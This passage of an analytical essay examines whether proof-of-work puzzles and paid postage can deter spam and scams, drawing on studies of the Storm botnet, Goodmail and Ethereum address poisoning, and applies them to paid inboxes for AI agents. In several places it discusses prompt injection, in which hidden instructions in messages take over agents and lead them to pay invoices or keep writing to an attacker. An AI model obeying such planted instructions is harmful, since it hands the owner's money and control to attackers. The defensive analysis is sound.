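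The estimate of how many honest senders would be shut out seems to me the weakest part of the argument, because it assumes that each sender has only one computer. At Laurie and Clayton's own prices, a business that sends 1,000 emails a day could meet the six-minute requirement with four machines for about $4 a day, which would be irritating but not ruinous. The finding about hijacked computers is stronger, because a spammer who has hijacked a million machines pays none of the costs that honest senders pay, however hard the puzzle is.

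The calculations also assumed a puzzle for every email, whereas Dwork and Naor exempted known senders. Laurie and Clayton considered exemptions and other additions, but expected such schemes to be "very complex and, we believe, very fragile". Clayton (2018), in *Proof of Work is the worst way to do a BlockChain*, restated the main point more bluntly, saying that the bad guys have more computers than the good guys. Some of these computers are stolen, but spammers earn enough to buy them, so the puzzle only drives out spam with low profit margins.

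### What changed between May and September

The figures above come from the version of September 2004. An earlier version, which Laurie and Clayton dated May 2004, differs in several places.

| | May 2004 | September 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Emails per day | 57 billion | 72.4 billion |
| Share that is spam | 56% | 65% |
| Honest emails per computer per day, without lists | 75 | 60 |
| Income a spammer needs per machine per day | $1.75 | $2.00 |
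| Limit that makes spam unprofitable | 1,750 a day | 2,000 a day |
| Honest senders over that limit | 0.13% | 0.62% |
| Limit that cuts spam to 1%, with a million hijacked computers | 250 a day | 250 a day |
| Honest senders over that limit | 1.56% | 1.56% |
| Profit per sale an advertiser needs if spam costs 0.1 cents | $4.35 | $33.33 |

The share of honest senders who would exceed the unprofitability limit rises almost fivefold in the September version, even though the limit is looser, because only that version allows for slow computers in its count.

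In September, Laurie and Clayton thanked Ted Wobber, one of Abadi's co-authors, for spotting an "arithmetic howler" in the first version, but they didn't say what it was. It was probably the $4.35, because their inputs at the time (0.1 cents per email and one sale per 43,000 emails) give about $43.50. Fake medicines and phone contracts would still have been profitable enough to advertise at that cost, so correcting the figure doesn't change the conclusion.

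They later narrowed their conclusion, however. In May they wrote that proof of work would not solve the spam problem. By September they had ruled out only a simple scheme in which every email carries a proof. The two main replies both propose more complicated schemes.

### A lower price for senders with a good record

Liu and Camp (2006), in *When Proof of Work Works*, accepted the May figures but dropped the assumption that every sender faces the same puzzle. They cited data from CipherTrust, an anti-spam company, showing that 30% of email came from internet addresses it had never seen, and that more than 95% of this email was malicious. Harder puzzles for unfamiliar addresses would therefore fall mostly on hijacked machines.

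In their main example, a new sender has to spend 350 seconds of computing time on each email. After 14 emails with no spam detected, this falls to 10 seconds. If the filter detects a spam message, the requirement returns to 350 seconds for each of the next 14 emails. They simulated this with a filter that catches 99% of spam and wrongly flags 1% of honest email. Spammers spent an average of 349 seconds per email and honest senders spent 52.

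This is a serious answer to Laurie and Clayton, because the work required to send an email now depends on how the sender has behaved. It also works with a fairly poor filter, because a single detection raises the work required for the sender's next ten emails. When an email required 20 seconds of computation normally and 370 seconds during the penalty, spammers still spent an average of 348 seconds per email with a filter that caught only 60% of their messages.

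False alarms do much more damage. If the filter flags an honest email with probability e, the high price is H, the low price is L, and each penalty lasts m emails, an honest sender spends on average about

L + (H − L) × [1 − (1 − e)^m]

With proof-of-work times of 350 and 10 seconds and a ten-email penalty, a 1% false-alarm rate gives an average of about 42 seconds per email, close to the result of Liu and Camp's simulation. The average rises to 146 seconds at a 5% rate and 231 at 10%. Liu and Camp assumed that honest senders could bear at most 50 seconds, a limit the average reaches at a false-alarm rate of about 1.2%.

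John Levine, an email expert and long-standing critic of paid email, replied on CircleID that spammers adapt. He argued that they had large reserves of hijacked computers and could look up which ones had good reputations and send from those. It wouldn't take much spam before the owners complained that they could no longer send email. One commenter objected that a typical home computer sends too little email to earn a good reputation, and that the companies that do earn one can afford to protect their machines.

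I think Liu and Camp have the stronger argument about bulk spam. A stolen reputation lets a spammer send only one or two emails with little proof of work before the filter detects the spam and requires more. But one such email may be enough for a scam or prompt injection, because the agent will have read it before the filter lowers the sender's reputation.

The scheme was never tested in practice. Liu, in *The Economics of Proof-of-Work*, admitted that it assumed everyone would adopt it at once, and suggested that low adoption might be why proof of work wasn't effective. Clayton wrote in 2018 that nobody had implemented the scheme, because it is less simple than an email that carries its own proof. Accounts of what Dwork, the inventor, thought also conflict. Levine reported that she had agreed that hijacked computers made proof of work unusable, but Clayton remembered her being positive about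 it at a conference in the summer of 2004.

### A charge on suspected spam

*Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange* (Gardner-Stephen, 2007) proposes a scheme that doesn't use reputations. An ordinary spam filter checks each email, and the sender must do about an hour of computation if the email looks suspicious. Other email requires no computation. If the filter is right 99.9% of the time, only one honest email in a thousand requires the computation, for an average of 3.6 seconds per honest email. Almost every spam message requires it, so sending spam takes about 1,000 times as much computation as sending honest email. With a filter that is right 95% of the time, the ratio falls to about 20.

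The best argument for this scheme is that it makes the filter's mistakes less harmful, so the recipient can use a much stricter filter. Deleting every email that has a 5% chance of being spam would lose too much honest email. But it is reasonable to ask the senders of those emails to do some work, because an honest sender who cares about the message can still get it delivered.

Gardner-Stephen overstates the effect on spam. He estimates that spammers control ten million computers and calculates that if each sent 24 emails a day, they could send 24 million in total. The correct total is 240 million, or one for every two internet users at the time instead of one for every 20. Spammers could also ignore the puzzles and rely on the filter missing some of their emails. A hijacked computer that attempts 47,000 emails a day, as Laurie and Clayton estimated, would get 47 past a 99.9% accurate filter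 without solving any puzzles.

He discusses spammers who keep rewriting a message until the filter accepts it. His remedies include temporarily blocking anyone who repeatedly declines the puzzle, and adding randomness so that the filter's response reveals less. He concedes that if most people use the same few filters, spammers can test their messages privately on their own copies.

An hour on Laurie and Clayton's $1-a-day computer costs about four cents. Charging the sender is a sensible response to a message that might waste the reader's time, but a prompt injection might empty the reader's account. If a filter suspects that a message contains hidden instructions for an agent, the agent should refuse it or show it to a person, even if the sender has spent the four cents.

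### Postage in real money

Microsoft's Penny Black project, named after the first British postage stamp, explored ways to make senders use up resources to send email. According to eWeek's *A Penny For Your Spam*, these resources included cash, processor time and memory. Abadi, Birrell and Wobber designed a "ticket server" for the project in *Bankable Postage for Network Services*. A sender collects tickets in advance, so nobody has to wait six minutes for an email to leave. The sender attaches one ticket to each email, and the recipient asks the server whether the ticket is valid and unused. But this requires a server that everyone trusts, and Liu worried that Microsoft could use it to learn who writes to whom. In 2007 Liu still described Penny Black as ongoing research.

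Goodmail Systems got much further. It sold certification to commercial senders, whose emails appeared in the inbox with a blue ribbon. *AOL to charge fee as way to cut spam* (Swartz, 2006) reported that America Online (AOL), then a large email provider, would charge advertisers $2 to $3 per 1,000 messages, or 0.2 to 0.3 cents each. That is at least twice the most that spammers had charged, 0.1 cents per message, so a compulsory fee of that size might well have stopped much of the advertising spam. But the fee was optional, so spammers could keep sending ordinary email and hope it got past the filters.

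The strongest opposition came from honest senders. The digital-rights group EFF feared that nonprofits with large mailing lists would have to pay or have their email go undelivered. After a coalition of nonprofits, unions and small businesses started a petition, AOL offered qualifying nonprofits a free equivalent of its paid delivery service, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Debate rages over plan to let charities messages bypass spam filters*.

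Several American cable and phone companies joined Goodmail, but Yahoo, one of its two original partners, left in February 2010. Yahoo wanted more control over its incoming mail, according to Word to the Wise's *Yahoo stops offering preferred delivery to Goodmail certified email* (2010). Netimperative reported that Goodmail closed a year later, after takeover talks collapsed. CircleID's *Goodmail shutting down* (2011) says the company had struggled to find customers even when it gave the service away. Word to the Wise's *Goodmail shutting down* (2011) says most senders' email already arrived well enough without Goodmail, so the improvement wasn't worth the price.

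Goodmail never charged spammers, so its failure is weak evidence about whether a compulsory fee would deter them. It does suggest that honest senders won't pay when a free alternative works almost as well. Paid inboxes for agents have the same problem if senders can also reach the agents' owners by ordinary email.

### Levine's objections

Levine had been arguing against email postage since at least 2002. His most technical objection was that spammers would attach fake stamps, so someone would have to check every stamp with its issuer, including those on spam. Levine (2003) estimated in *Stopping spam isn't as easy as you might hope* that Americans' mail servers handled perhaps 100 billion delivery attempts a day, about a thousand times the number of credit card payments.

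*How much money is there in e-postage?* (Levine, 2005) calculates how much the bank in such a system could spend on checking stamps. If 10 billion of the world's 100 billion daily emails carry a one-cent stamp and the bank keeps a tenth of the money, it earns $10 million a day. If it also has to reject fake stamps on 80 billion spam emails, it can spend about a hundredth of a cent on each check, before any other expenses.

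Part of this objection no longer applies. With the x402 payments described earlier, a stranger's software can pay a few cents without opening an account, and an agent's inbox needs to charge only for first messages from strangers. But nobody has shown that this works at the scale of email. The 138 million x402 payments counted on the Base blockchain in more than a year equal about 0.14% of Levine's estimate of one day's email.

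Levine (2004), in *the e-postage argument*, pointed out that e-postage would require settling accounts between about 10,000 internet providers, many of them abroad. An American provider might have to send 50 cents to each of five companies in Bangladesh, and deal with those that never paid. Digital tokens largely solve this problem because the money moves directly from the sender's wallet to the recipient's. When someone suggested Bitcoin to him, Levine (2014), in *e-postage still doesn't work, why IPv6 isn't ready for prime time*, replied that the bank was only one of many problems, each fatal.

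Stolen postage is the most important of the other problems with paid email. In *e-postage yet again, was anybody else been spammed by "no-ip.com" yet?*, Levine (2002) imagined a virus that sends 50,000 emails overnight at two cents each and leaves the computer's owner with a $1,000 bill. The provider would lose customers if it insisted on payment, but if it waived the charge for victims, every spammer would claim to be one. Supporters of postage replied that people would protect their computers better after one such bill. Levine doubted it, because people who received huge phone bills after a similar fraud negotiated them down or refused to pay.

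Real money limits a thief more than computation does, because a hijacked computer can solve puzzles for as long as it stays on but can't spend more than its owner's account allows. A participant in the discussion around Levine (2009), *Proof of Work -> atmospheric carbon*, suggested for roughly this reason that stolen postage might be less of a problem with real money. Levine wasn't persuaded. I think the participant had a point, at least for prepaid balances. If each of a million wallets holds $5, the thief can steal at most $5 million in postage. That is still plenty for someone who needs only a few hundred messages to reach valuable agents. Blockchain payments are also hard to reverse, so the victim has nobody to ask for the money back.

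Levine also predicted that people would invent scams to collect postage, such as a chain letter that promises coupons for free beer to anyone who writes to a certain address. In the equivalent attack on agents, described earlier, a hijacked agent keeps writing to the attacker's paid inbox. An agent may be easier to fool than a person, and it can write much faster.

Noncommercial mailing lists couldn't survive if they had to pay for each subscriber, so every serious proposal lets recipients exempt them. An agent's owner can exempt a list with one click, and anyone who can post to that list can then reach the agent for free.

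### Puzzles for AI crawlers and agents

Proof of work returned in 2025, this time to protect websites from the programs that collect text for AI companies. Anubis and similar tools make a visitor's browser solve a hashcash-style puzzle before showing the page. A visitor who succeeds receives a pass for later pages, so the more pages a crawler reads, the less computation it does per page. Laurie and Clayton's objection applies here too, because a puzzle that a cheap phone can solve in a few seconds is trivial for a company with a data centre. The puzzle may still stop simple crawlers, but that is because they don't run the code in web pages, not because it takes too much computation.

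*Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026) proposes a puzzle that requires a language model, meant to let agents into a website while keeping out simple scripts that flood it with junk. The server fills a secret template with random names and facts to produce a report of several hundred words, then asks a question about it. Because the server chose the facts, it can work out the answer directly, and creating and checking a puzzle takes about a third of a millisecond.

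Eight language models answered 96.5% of these questions correctly, with median response times between 1.4 and 6.1 seconds. Two simple scripts answered 21% and 4% correctly. The better script would need about five attempts to get through, so the server would have to limit retries or discard its easier questions, as Xu and Li suggest. The models used an average of 1,647 tokens per puzzle, which would cost less than a tenth of a cent at an assumed price of 50 cents per million tokens.

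This could reduce flooding by simple scripts. It does nothing against an attacker who already uses a language model to write convincing messages, and Xu and Li acknowledge that a malicious agent can pass the test. They also note that a client could use a model to get in and then let a script take over, so one use of the model would cover many requests.

Some of the old objections to computational puzzles matter less for agents. An agent can wait six minutes, and it usually runs on a server, which is faster than the handheld computer that Laurie and Clayton estimated might need an hour for a ten-second puzzle. An owner can also require a puzzle at their own agent's address without persuading everyone else to change their email software.

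The volume of honest messages could become a bigger problem, however, if agents send them. A person looking for a caterer might write to three companies, but an agent could write to 300. With the six-minute puzzle, that would take one computer about 30 hours. The more strangers honest agents contact, the harder it becomes to tell them from spammers by volume, and to set a puzzle or fee that stops only the spammers.

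The 1% target is also less adequate against prompt injection than against flooding. The average person in Laurie and Clayton's data received 45 legitimate emails a day, so spam at 1% of that volume is about three messages a week. That is too few to flood an inbox, but if all three contain hidden instructions, an agent still faces three attempts a week to take it over.

A puzzle hard enough to deter an attacker who expects a large payoff is impractical for legitimate senders. In the earlier example, the fee had to reach $195 to deter the invoice thief. At $1 per computer per day, the equivalent puzzle would keep a flour supplier's computer busy for more than six months before the supplier could send the bakery one message. A criminal with a million hijacked computers could divide the work among them and finish in 17 seconds.

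## What spam earns per message

Laurie and Clayton assumed that about three in every 100,000 spam emails led to a sale. Four years later, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues measured the rate by taking part in a real spam operation. Their paper, *Spamalytics* (2008), reports 28 attempted purchases from almost 350 million emails, a rate about 370 times lower. A charge of a thousandth of a cent per email would have cost the sender more than the campaign took in.

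### Inside the Storm botnet

A botnet is a network of hijacked computers that criminals control remotely. In the Storm botnet, a few master servers issued orders. Infected computers reachable from the internet served as proxies, which relayed the orders, and the rest served as workers, which sent the spam. Each worker fetched jobs from a proxy. A job included a template, a list of addresses, and lists of links and subject lines to fill the template's blanks.

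Kanich and colleagues ran eight Storm proxies on machines they controlled. As orders to Storm's workers passed through, the team's software replaced the spammers' links with links to the team's own websites. The workers still emailed the spammers' targets, but anyone who clicked reached a harmless copy of the spammers' site.

The copied pharmacy let visitors fill a shopping cart but showed an error page at checkout. The other two campaigns spread Storm itself by telling people they needed a program to view an electronic postcard. The team's version of the program only reported that someone had run it. The team also tried to exclude visits from security companies' software, for instance by ignoring computers that loaded no images and ran no scripts.

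| | Pharmacy | Postcard | April Fool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails sent | 347,590,389 | 83,655,479 | 40,135,487 |
| Accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 21,100,000 | 10,100,000 |
| Visits to the website | 10,522 | 3,827 | 2,721 |
| Attempted purchases or infections | 28 | 316 | 225 |
| Emails per success | 12.4 million | 265,000 | 178,000 |

About three quarters of the emails were never delivered, because the address was invalid or the mail server refused them. The team couldn't count how many of the rest reached an inbox, so it added test accounts to Storm's address lists to see how spam filters handled the emails. Gmail put about 7 in 100,000 pharmacy emails in the inbox, and Hotmail put none there. A commercial filter at the team's department let through 131 in 100,000.

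### The break-even fee

The 28 shopping carts came to $2,731.88, or about $98 each. Spread over all the emails, that is $7.86 per million, or 0.00079 cents per email. The break-even fee must have been lower than that, because the spammer also had other costs.

| Fee per email | Postage for the whole campaign | Average bill per hijacked computer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 cents | $3,476 | 11 cents |
| 0.01 cents | $34,759 | $1.11 |
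| 1 cent | $3.5 million | $111 |

Black's service charges strangers eight cents, about 10,000 times the break-even fee. Honest senders would hardly notice a fee large enough to end this campaign.

The last column shows who might have paid. A commentator on CircleID (2008) suggested postage of a hundredth of a cent after reading the Storm results, then dropped the idea because the owners of hijacked computers would pay it. At that price, the owners of the 31,348 computers that sent the pharmacy emails would have owed an average of $1.11, which many would never notice. A one-cent fee is better in this respect because people would notice an unexplained bill for $111.

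The Storm figures also change Laurie and Clayton's result. They thought spammers might charge advertisers 0.1 cents per email, since that came to $33.33 per sale. At Storm's sales rate, the same charge would have come to about $12,400 per sale, which no seller of pills could afford. A spammer who bought computers and needed $2 a day from each would have had to send 254,000 emails a day per machine, and a puzzle that took a third of a second per email would have prevented that. But Storm's owners hadn't bought their computers, so the objection about hijacked machines still applies.

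The estimate is based on only 28 purchases, so chance alone could plausibly put the true number anywhere from 19 to 40, which gives revenue of roughly $5 to $11 per million emails. Some of the 28 buyers might also have backed out or had their cards declined. Kanich and colleagues call their results a single data point and strongly warn other researchers against applying the rates elsewhere. Even if revenue were 100 times higher, a one-cent fee per email would be more than 12 times the average revenue per email.

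A bigger uncertainty is whether paying the fee gets an email past the spam filters. The calculation assumes that paid emails would have been filtered like free ones, but a paid inbox normally delivers any email whose sender has paid. Suppose that only 0.131% of the emails reached an inbox, as happened at the team's department. About 455,000 people would have received the pharmacy email in their inbox, and 2.3% of them would have clicked. That click rate is plausible, because Kanich and colleagues quote a response rate of 2.15% for paper direct mail. The takings would have been 0.6 cents per delivered email, about 760 times the average for all emails sent. A one-cent fee would still have ended the campaign, but a fee of a tenth of a cent might not have.

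The infection campaigns are closer to takeover, since the attacker gains control of a machine. Per email, the postcard campaign succeeded 47 times as often as the pharmacy campaign, and the April Fool campaign 70 times as often. With a one-cent fee, each infected computer would have cost about $2,650 in the postcard campaign and $1,780 in the April Fool campaign. That is a lot to pay for a home computer that sends spam, but an attacker might still profit at that price by taking over an agent that can pay a company's invoices.

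### What the spammers kept

Kanich and colleagues' proxies handled only about 1.5% of Storm's workers. Scaling up from that share, they estimated that the whole botnet's pharmacy spam took in about $7,000 a day, or $9,500 on days when the campaign was running. At the higher rate, a full year would bring in about $3.5 million. They called this extrapolation dangerous because the sample was so small.

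The spammer kept only part of that money. Pharmacy spammers usually advertised for an affiliate program, a business that ran the websites, shipped the drugs and paid them a commission on each sale. Kanich and colleagues assumed an even split, which leaves the spammer with about $4 per million emails. The reported price for hiring someone to send a million emails was almost $80, so hiring a botnet would have made sense only at a twentieth of that price. The researchers concluded that Storm's owners were probably sending the pharmacy spam for themselves.

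Later evidence suggests that large botnets could deliver email much more cheaply. Stone-Gross, Holz and colleagues note in *The Underground Economy of Spam* that owners often rent their botnets to criminal organisations. Virus Bulletin's *Cutwail botnet sent 1.7 trillion spam messages* (2011) reports that researchers gained access to servers controlling another botnet, Cutwail, and found that these had sent over 1.7 trillion emails between June 2009 and August 2010. The operators made "several million". If that means $3 million to $5 million, then after allowing for servers the researchers couldn't see, they earned roughly $1 to $2 per million emails. A fee of a thousandth of a cent per email would add $10 to the cost of sending a million.

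The most detailed evidence comes from databases leaked when people involved in rival pharmacy programs hacked each other. *PharmaLeaks*, by McCoy, Pitsillidis and colleagues, uses data from three programs to analyse more than $185 million in sales. The researchers had placed test orders with all three in earlier studies, and they found every one of those orders in the leaked records.

These records raise the estimated value of a customer. SpamIt, the program that specialised in email spam, took in $92 million from 535,365 customers in almost three years, or about $172 each including repeat orders. But spammers typically received only 30% to 40% of sales. At Storm's rate of one buyer per 12.4 million emails, a spammer would have earned between $4.20 and $5.50 per million emails, even if they earned commission on every repeat order. The programs couldn't have paid much postage either, since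 their profit was only 10% to 20% of sales.

The leaked records also cast doubt on the estimate for Storm. SpamIt paid the operator of Storm and a later botnet, Waledac, only $169,000 for advertising its sites directly, compared with the $1.75 million a year that the extrapolation implies. McCoy and colleagues point out that the operator may have earned more from other programs or by renting out the botnets. Still, the payments give no reason to think that the break-even fee was much higher.

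Estimates for the whole industry are similar. *The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimates that spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million a year worldwide. At the 120 billion spam emails a day that Kanich and colleagues cite for 2008, that is about $4.60 per million emails. The paper also estimates that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, or about $100 for every dollar it brought in.

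Spam can also cost an AI agent more to read than it earns the sender. At 50 cents per million tokens, the price assumed earlier for Xu and Li's puzzles, an agent spends 0.025 cents reading a 500-token message. That is more than 30 times what the pharmacy campaign took in per email, so a fee that covered only the agent's reading costs would make this kind of flooding unprofitable.

If email required postage, some of the advertising would move elsewhere, because sellers already had another profitable way to reach customers. GlavMed, SpamIt's sister program, relied mainly on manipulated search results and took in $81 million, almost as much as SpamIt. The highest-paid affiliate in the leaked records earned $4.6 million from advertising on the web. Web pages are also a way to reach AI agents without paying postage.

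Payment processing was a weak point for both email and web sellers. Three payment companies handled 84% of the revenue of GlavMed and SpamIt, and *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues) describes research on undermining the payment networks that such sellers depend on. If a seller can't accept cards, V falls to almost nothing, and nobody has to charge honest senders. Blocking card payments works less well against a thief who persuades an agent to send digital tokens, which need no bank.

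### What language models could change

Language models could make scams cheaper to write, more persuasive and more lucrative. The calculations below use assumed figures to estimate which of these changes would matter most.

Cheaper writing makes little difference to bulk spam. Storm's templates already varied the wording of every email automatically, at almost no cost. If a model wrote 300 tokens for each recipient, at 50 cents per million tokens, a million emails would cost $150 to write, or 19 times what the pharmacy campaign took in per million emails.

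In an experiment Herley cites, personalised phishing fooled 4.5 times as many people as generic phishing. If individually written emails improved sales by the same factor, pharmacy spam would take in $35 per million emails and lose money even without a fee. The spammer would do better to have the model write a single, more persuasive email to send to everybody.

Using the model only on people who respond is also cheap. Suppose it had a 20,000-token conversation with each of the pharmacy's 10,522 visitors, at one cent per conversation, and persuaded 1% of them to buy. The pharmacy would have made 105 sales instead of 28, for an extra $105 in computing.

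| Assumed change | Takings per million emails | Cost of the model | Break-even fee per email |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Storm as measured) | $7.86 | $0 | 0.0008 cents |
| Individual emails, 4.5 times the sales | $35 | $150 | Unprofitable even without a fee |
| One better email for everyone, 4.5 times the sales | $35 | Almost nothing | 0.0035 cents |
| Conversation with every visitor, 1% buy | $30 | $0.30 | 0.003 cents |
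| Individual emails, 4.5 times the successes, $10,000 from each victim | $3,625 | $150 | 0.35 cents |

The break-even fees are upper limits because they leave out the spammer's other costs. The payoff matters most, so Carlini and colleagues' prediction that models will let criminals tailor attacks to millions of people seems more plausible for thefts of thousands of dollars than for sales of pills.

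A one-cent fee would still be enough in every row. For individually written emails with 4.5 times the success rate, it would stop being enough once the average victim lost about $28,000. In paid inboxes such as AIBTC's, most messages in the conversations would be free because replies aren't charged.

### From human buyers to AI agents

The pharmacy's average sale of $98 is a poor guide to what an attacker could gain from an agent. Its customers wanted the pills, and many ordered again. The seller had to buy and ship the drugs, refund unhappy customers and pay the card processor, while a thief has no goods to deliver and can take everything in an account.

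The success rate may differ even more. Storm sent 12.4 million emails per sale because filters stopped most of them and people ignored most of the rest, whereas an agent may read every message that reaches it. If each success pays $98, an attacker breaks even at one success in about 9,800 messages with a one-cent fee, or one in 98 with a $1 fee. An agent could therefore be far more careful than a person clicking on links and still be a profitable target.

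Storm's average also covers millions of people who differ in their tastes and in how easily they are fooled. Agents built on the same model with similar instructions are more alike, so a message that fools one could work close to 100% of the time until someone fixes the weakness. A fee based on the average success rate of past messages would be far too low to stop that attack.

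## Scams on channels that already charge the sender

Storm's owners sent their email for free, so nobody knows what they would have done if each message had cost a cent. Scammers on public blockchains and in online advertising pay for every attempt, and many make money. The best evidence comes from address poisoning, a scam on Ethereum, because the price of an attempt fell about sixfold in December 2025 while the scam stayed the same.

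### How address poisoning works

An Ethereum address is a string of 40 characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f. Hardly anyone can remember one, so people copy addresses from their list of past payments, and many wallet apps shorten them to the first and last few characters. Tsuchiya, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Blockchain Address Poisoning*, describe how attackers exploit this habit. Suppose the bakery pays its flour supplier in a stablecoin:

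1. The attacker's software sees the payment on the public blockchain.
2. It generates addresses until one begins and ends with the same characters as the supplier's.
3. Usually within 20 minutes, the attacker makes a transfer that adds this lookalike to the bakery's payment history.
4. Next month, the baker copies the wrong line and the flour money goes to the attacker. Nobody can reverse the payment.

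The transfer in step 3 takes one of three forms. The attacker can send the bakery a tiny sum of real money. They can record a transfer of zero from the bakery to the lookalike. The software behind popular tokens lets anyone do this without the bakery's permission. Or they can move a counterfeit token with a name such as "USDTT". The last two forms look like payments the bakery made.

The attacker pays a nonrefundable network fee for each of these transfers, so the fee is effectively a charge per message. The message is one line in the target's payment history. It contains no instructions and relies only on deception.

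Finding a lookalike also takes computation, like making a hashcash stamp, and each extra matching character multiplies the work by 16. For most attackers this cost was trivial. Tsuchiya and colleagues estimate that a typical large group needed about $43 of rented computing to produce its best lookalike, which matched 14 characters.

One of the largest thefts required only a small mistake by the victim. *The Anatomy of Address Poisoning on Ethereum* (Dau, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs it from the blockchain. In May 2024, the victim sent 0.05 ether to an address, possibly as a test before a bigger payment. Within minutes, an attacker added a lookalike address to the victim's transaction history, using a transfer of zero and a transfer of 0.05 in a counterfeit token. The lookalike's first four and last six characters matched those of the real address. About an hour later, the victim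 sent the lookalike $70 million in tokenised bitcoin. The thief later returned the money, according to a Cointelegraph report that Tsuchiya and colleagues cite.

### What happened when the fee fell

On December 3, 2025, Ethereum's developers activated an upgrade called Fusaka, which let the network handle more transactions and made each one cheaper. The upgrade works as a natural experiment in how scammers respond to prices, because it lowered the fee for everyone at once without changing the wallets or the trick.

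Andrey Sergeenkov, an independent researcher, compared the 73 days before and after the upgrade. He tracked "dust" transfers, which are too small to have an ordinary purpose, in 101 tokens. Protos' *Ethereum address poisoning spike, ‘wallets aren’t ready’ says researcher* and The Defiant's *Fusaka Upgrade Fuels Record Address Poisoning on Ethereum* report his results. Etherscan, which runs a website for looking up transactions, compares the 90 days before and after the upgrade in *Address Poisoning Attacks Are Rising on Ethereum*. Coin Metrics' *Ethereum’s Post Fusaka Activity Surge* covers November 2025 to January 2026.

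| | Before Fusaka | After Fusaka | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dust transactions per day (Sergeenkov) | 30,000 | 167,000 | 5.6 times |
| Transfers of the stablecoin USDT below one cent (Etherscan) | 4.2 million | 29.9 million | 7.1 times |
| Transfers of the stablecoin USDC below one cent (Etherscan) | 2.6 million | 14.9 million | 5.7 times |
| Stablecoin dust as a share of all transactions (Coin Metrics) | 3–5% | 10–15% | about 3 times |
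| Money stolen (Sergeenkov) | $4.9 million | $63.3 million | 13 times |
| Money stolen, without the largest theft (Sergeenkov) | $4.9 million | $13.3 million | 2.7 times |

All three counts of dust rose sharply. Some dust comes from token swaps and other legitimate small transactions, and other activity on Ethereum grew too. Daily transactions rose 30% in Etherscan's comparison and about 50% in Coin Metrics', and Coin Metrics attributes most of the growth to genuine use. But Etherscan found that stablecoin transfers above one cent held fairly steady while those below one cent multiplied, so general growth in activity can't explain the surge in dust.

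The transfers also came from a small number of active senders. Coin Metrics found one address that had sent almost three million dust transfers to more than a million recipients. Those transfers totaled about $5,175, or less than a fifth of a cent each, so the network fee was the main cost.

The losses are much harder to interpret, because a single theft of $50 million on December 19 accounts for most of the thirteenfold increase. Excluding that theft, losses rose 2.7 times, close to the 2.6-fold rise in successful thefts. Sergeenkov told Protos on March 9, 2026 that he had found almost $900,000 in further losses since his study ended in mid-February. That is roughly $37,000 a day, down from $67,000 a day before the upgrade, even though attackers were by then sending 200,000 to 350,000 poisoning transactions a day. Three thefts made up nearly $790,000 of the new losses, and the other 88 victims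 lost about $1,300 each on average. Because a few large thefts make up most of the total, losses over a few weeks are weak evidence of a fee's effect.

The counts of attempts and successful thefts are more informative. Attempts rose by a factor of 5.6 and thefts by only 2.6, so the success rate fell by more than half. The additional attempts presumably went to people who were less likely to fall for them or whom other attackers had already targeted.

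If the effect also works in reverse, a sixfold increase in the fee would cut attempts by 82% but successful thefts by only 62%. These figures are close to the earlier calculation from Herley's curve, in which a higher fee cut hostile messages by 81% and successful attacks by 58%. The match is partly luck, because the dollar amounts in that example were invented, but the theory did predict that attackers would give up their worst prospects first.

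Attackers' total spending on fees barely changed. They sent 5.6 times as many transactions at a sixth of the price, so they spent 93% as much as before. *Blockspace Under Pressure* predicts this stable spending for traders who compete for a fixed prize, and address poisoners compete in much the same way. In 79% of the successful thefts that Tsuchiya and colleagues found on Ethereum, more than one lookalike address had targeted the victim, and the earliest and most similar addresses tended to succeed. However, the prize wasn't entirely fixed, because cheaper attempts also led to more thefts.

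### Two years at about a dollar per attempt

Tsuchiya and colleagues searched transactions from July 2022 to June 2024 and found the figures cited in Etherscan's warning: 17 million poisoning attempts on Ethereum before the upgrade and 252.7 million on a cheaper blockchain. A poisoning transfer on Ethereum cost about a dollar at the time, which is what Milne charges people to contact him. He expects that price to make spam uneconomical.

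Charging for transfers didn't make address poisoning unprofitable. Tsuchiya and colleagues grouped the transfers by attacker, mainly using shared addresses and transactions. According to their figures, the seven largest groups together sent 15.6 million transfers, paid $15.2 million for them and received $70.6 million from victims. About one in 10,300 of their attempts succeeded, and the average theft was $46,500.

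The seven groups therefore took an average of $4.51 per transfer, compared with costs of 97 cents. The largest theft, of $20 million, should be excluded because the stablecoin's issuer froze the thief's address within an hour. That leaves $3.23 per transfer, which is a rough break-even fee for the groups combined. It is about 400,000 times what Storm's pharmacy campaign took in per email, because address poisoning succeeded far more often and each success was worth hundreds of times as much.

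A fee of $3.23 would have affected some attackers more than others. The largest group by number of addresses took in $12.5 million and paid $8.4 million in fees, so fees 50% higher would have wiped out its profit. Another group took in $4.8 million and paid only $203,000, so it could still have made a profit with fees twenty times higher. Some of the smaller groups lost money even at the existing price. Raising the fee would have driven out the least efficient attackers first and left the most efficient ones operating.

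Attackers also chose targets who held more stablecoins than ordinary users, and one group mostly attacked people with more than $10,000. People who made frequent or large payments attracted more attacks. But attackers made many transfers to imitate the addresses that exchanges use to handle customers' money, and none of these led to a theft. A higher fee would have given them a good reason to stop making those transfers.

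Even with this targeting, most thefts were too small to justify the cost. The groups spent about $10,000 in fees for every success, but half of all thefts on Ethereum were below $2,160. The profit came from a few victims' very large mistakes. The 30 largest thefts made up 67% of the money lost. Fees have little influence on the biggest losses. One victim lost $70 million when an attempt cost about a dollar, and another lost $50 million after attempts had become much cheaper.

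Other researchers also found that attackers stole large sums when fees were high. In *Characterizing Ethereum Address Poisoning Attack*, Guan and Li (2024) confirmed about $90 million in losses. They attributed 98% of the phishing addresses to four entities, but Tsuchiya and colleagues think this method merged separate groups because bots had copied transactions from several attackers. Dau and colleagues covered more tokens and a longer period, up to May 2025, and found 56 million attempts and $166 million in losses, including the $70 million that the thief returned.

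### A hundred times cheaper

BNB Smart Chain, a blockchain associated with the exchange Binance, works like Ethereum and uses the same kind of addresses, but a poisoning transfer there cost about a cent. Tsuchiya and colleagues measured poisoning on both chains over the same two years. The last three rows of the table are calculated from their totals.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain |
|---|---|---|
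| Cost of one poisoning transfer | about $1 | about 1 cent |
| Poisoning transfers | 17.4 million | 252.7 million |
| Addresses attacked | 1.3 million | 16.1 million |
| Successful thefts | 1,738 | 4,895 |
| Total stolen | $79.3 million | $4.5 million |
| Median theft | $2,160 | $85 |
| Transfers per theft | 10,000 | 51,600 |
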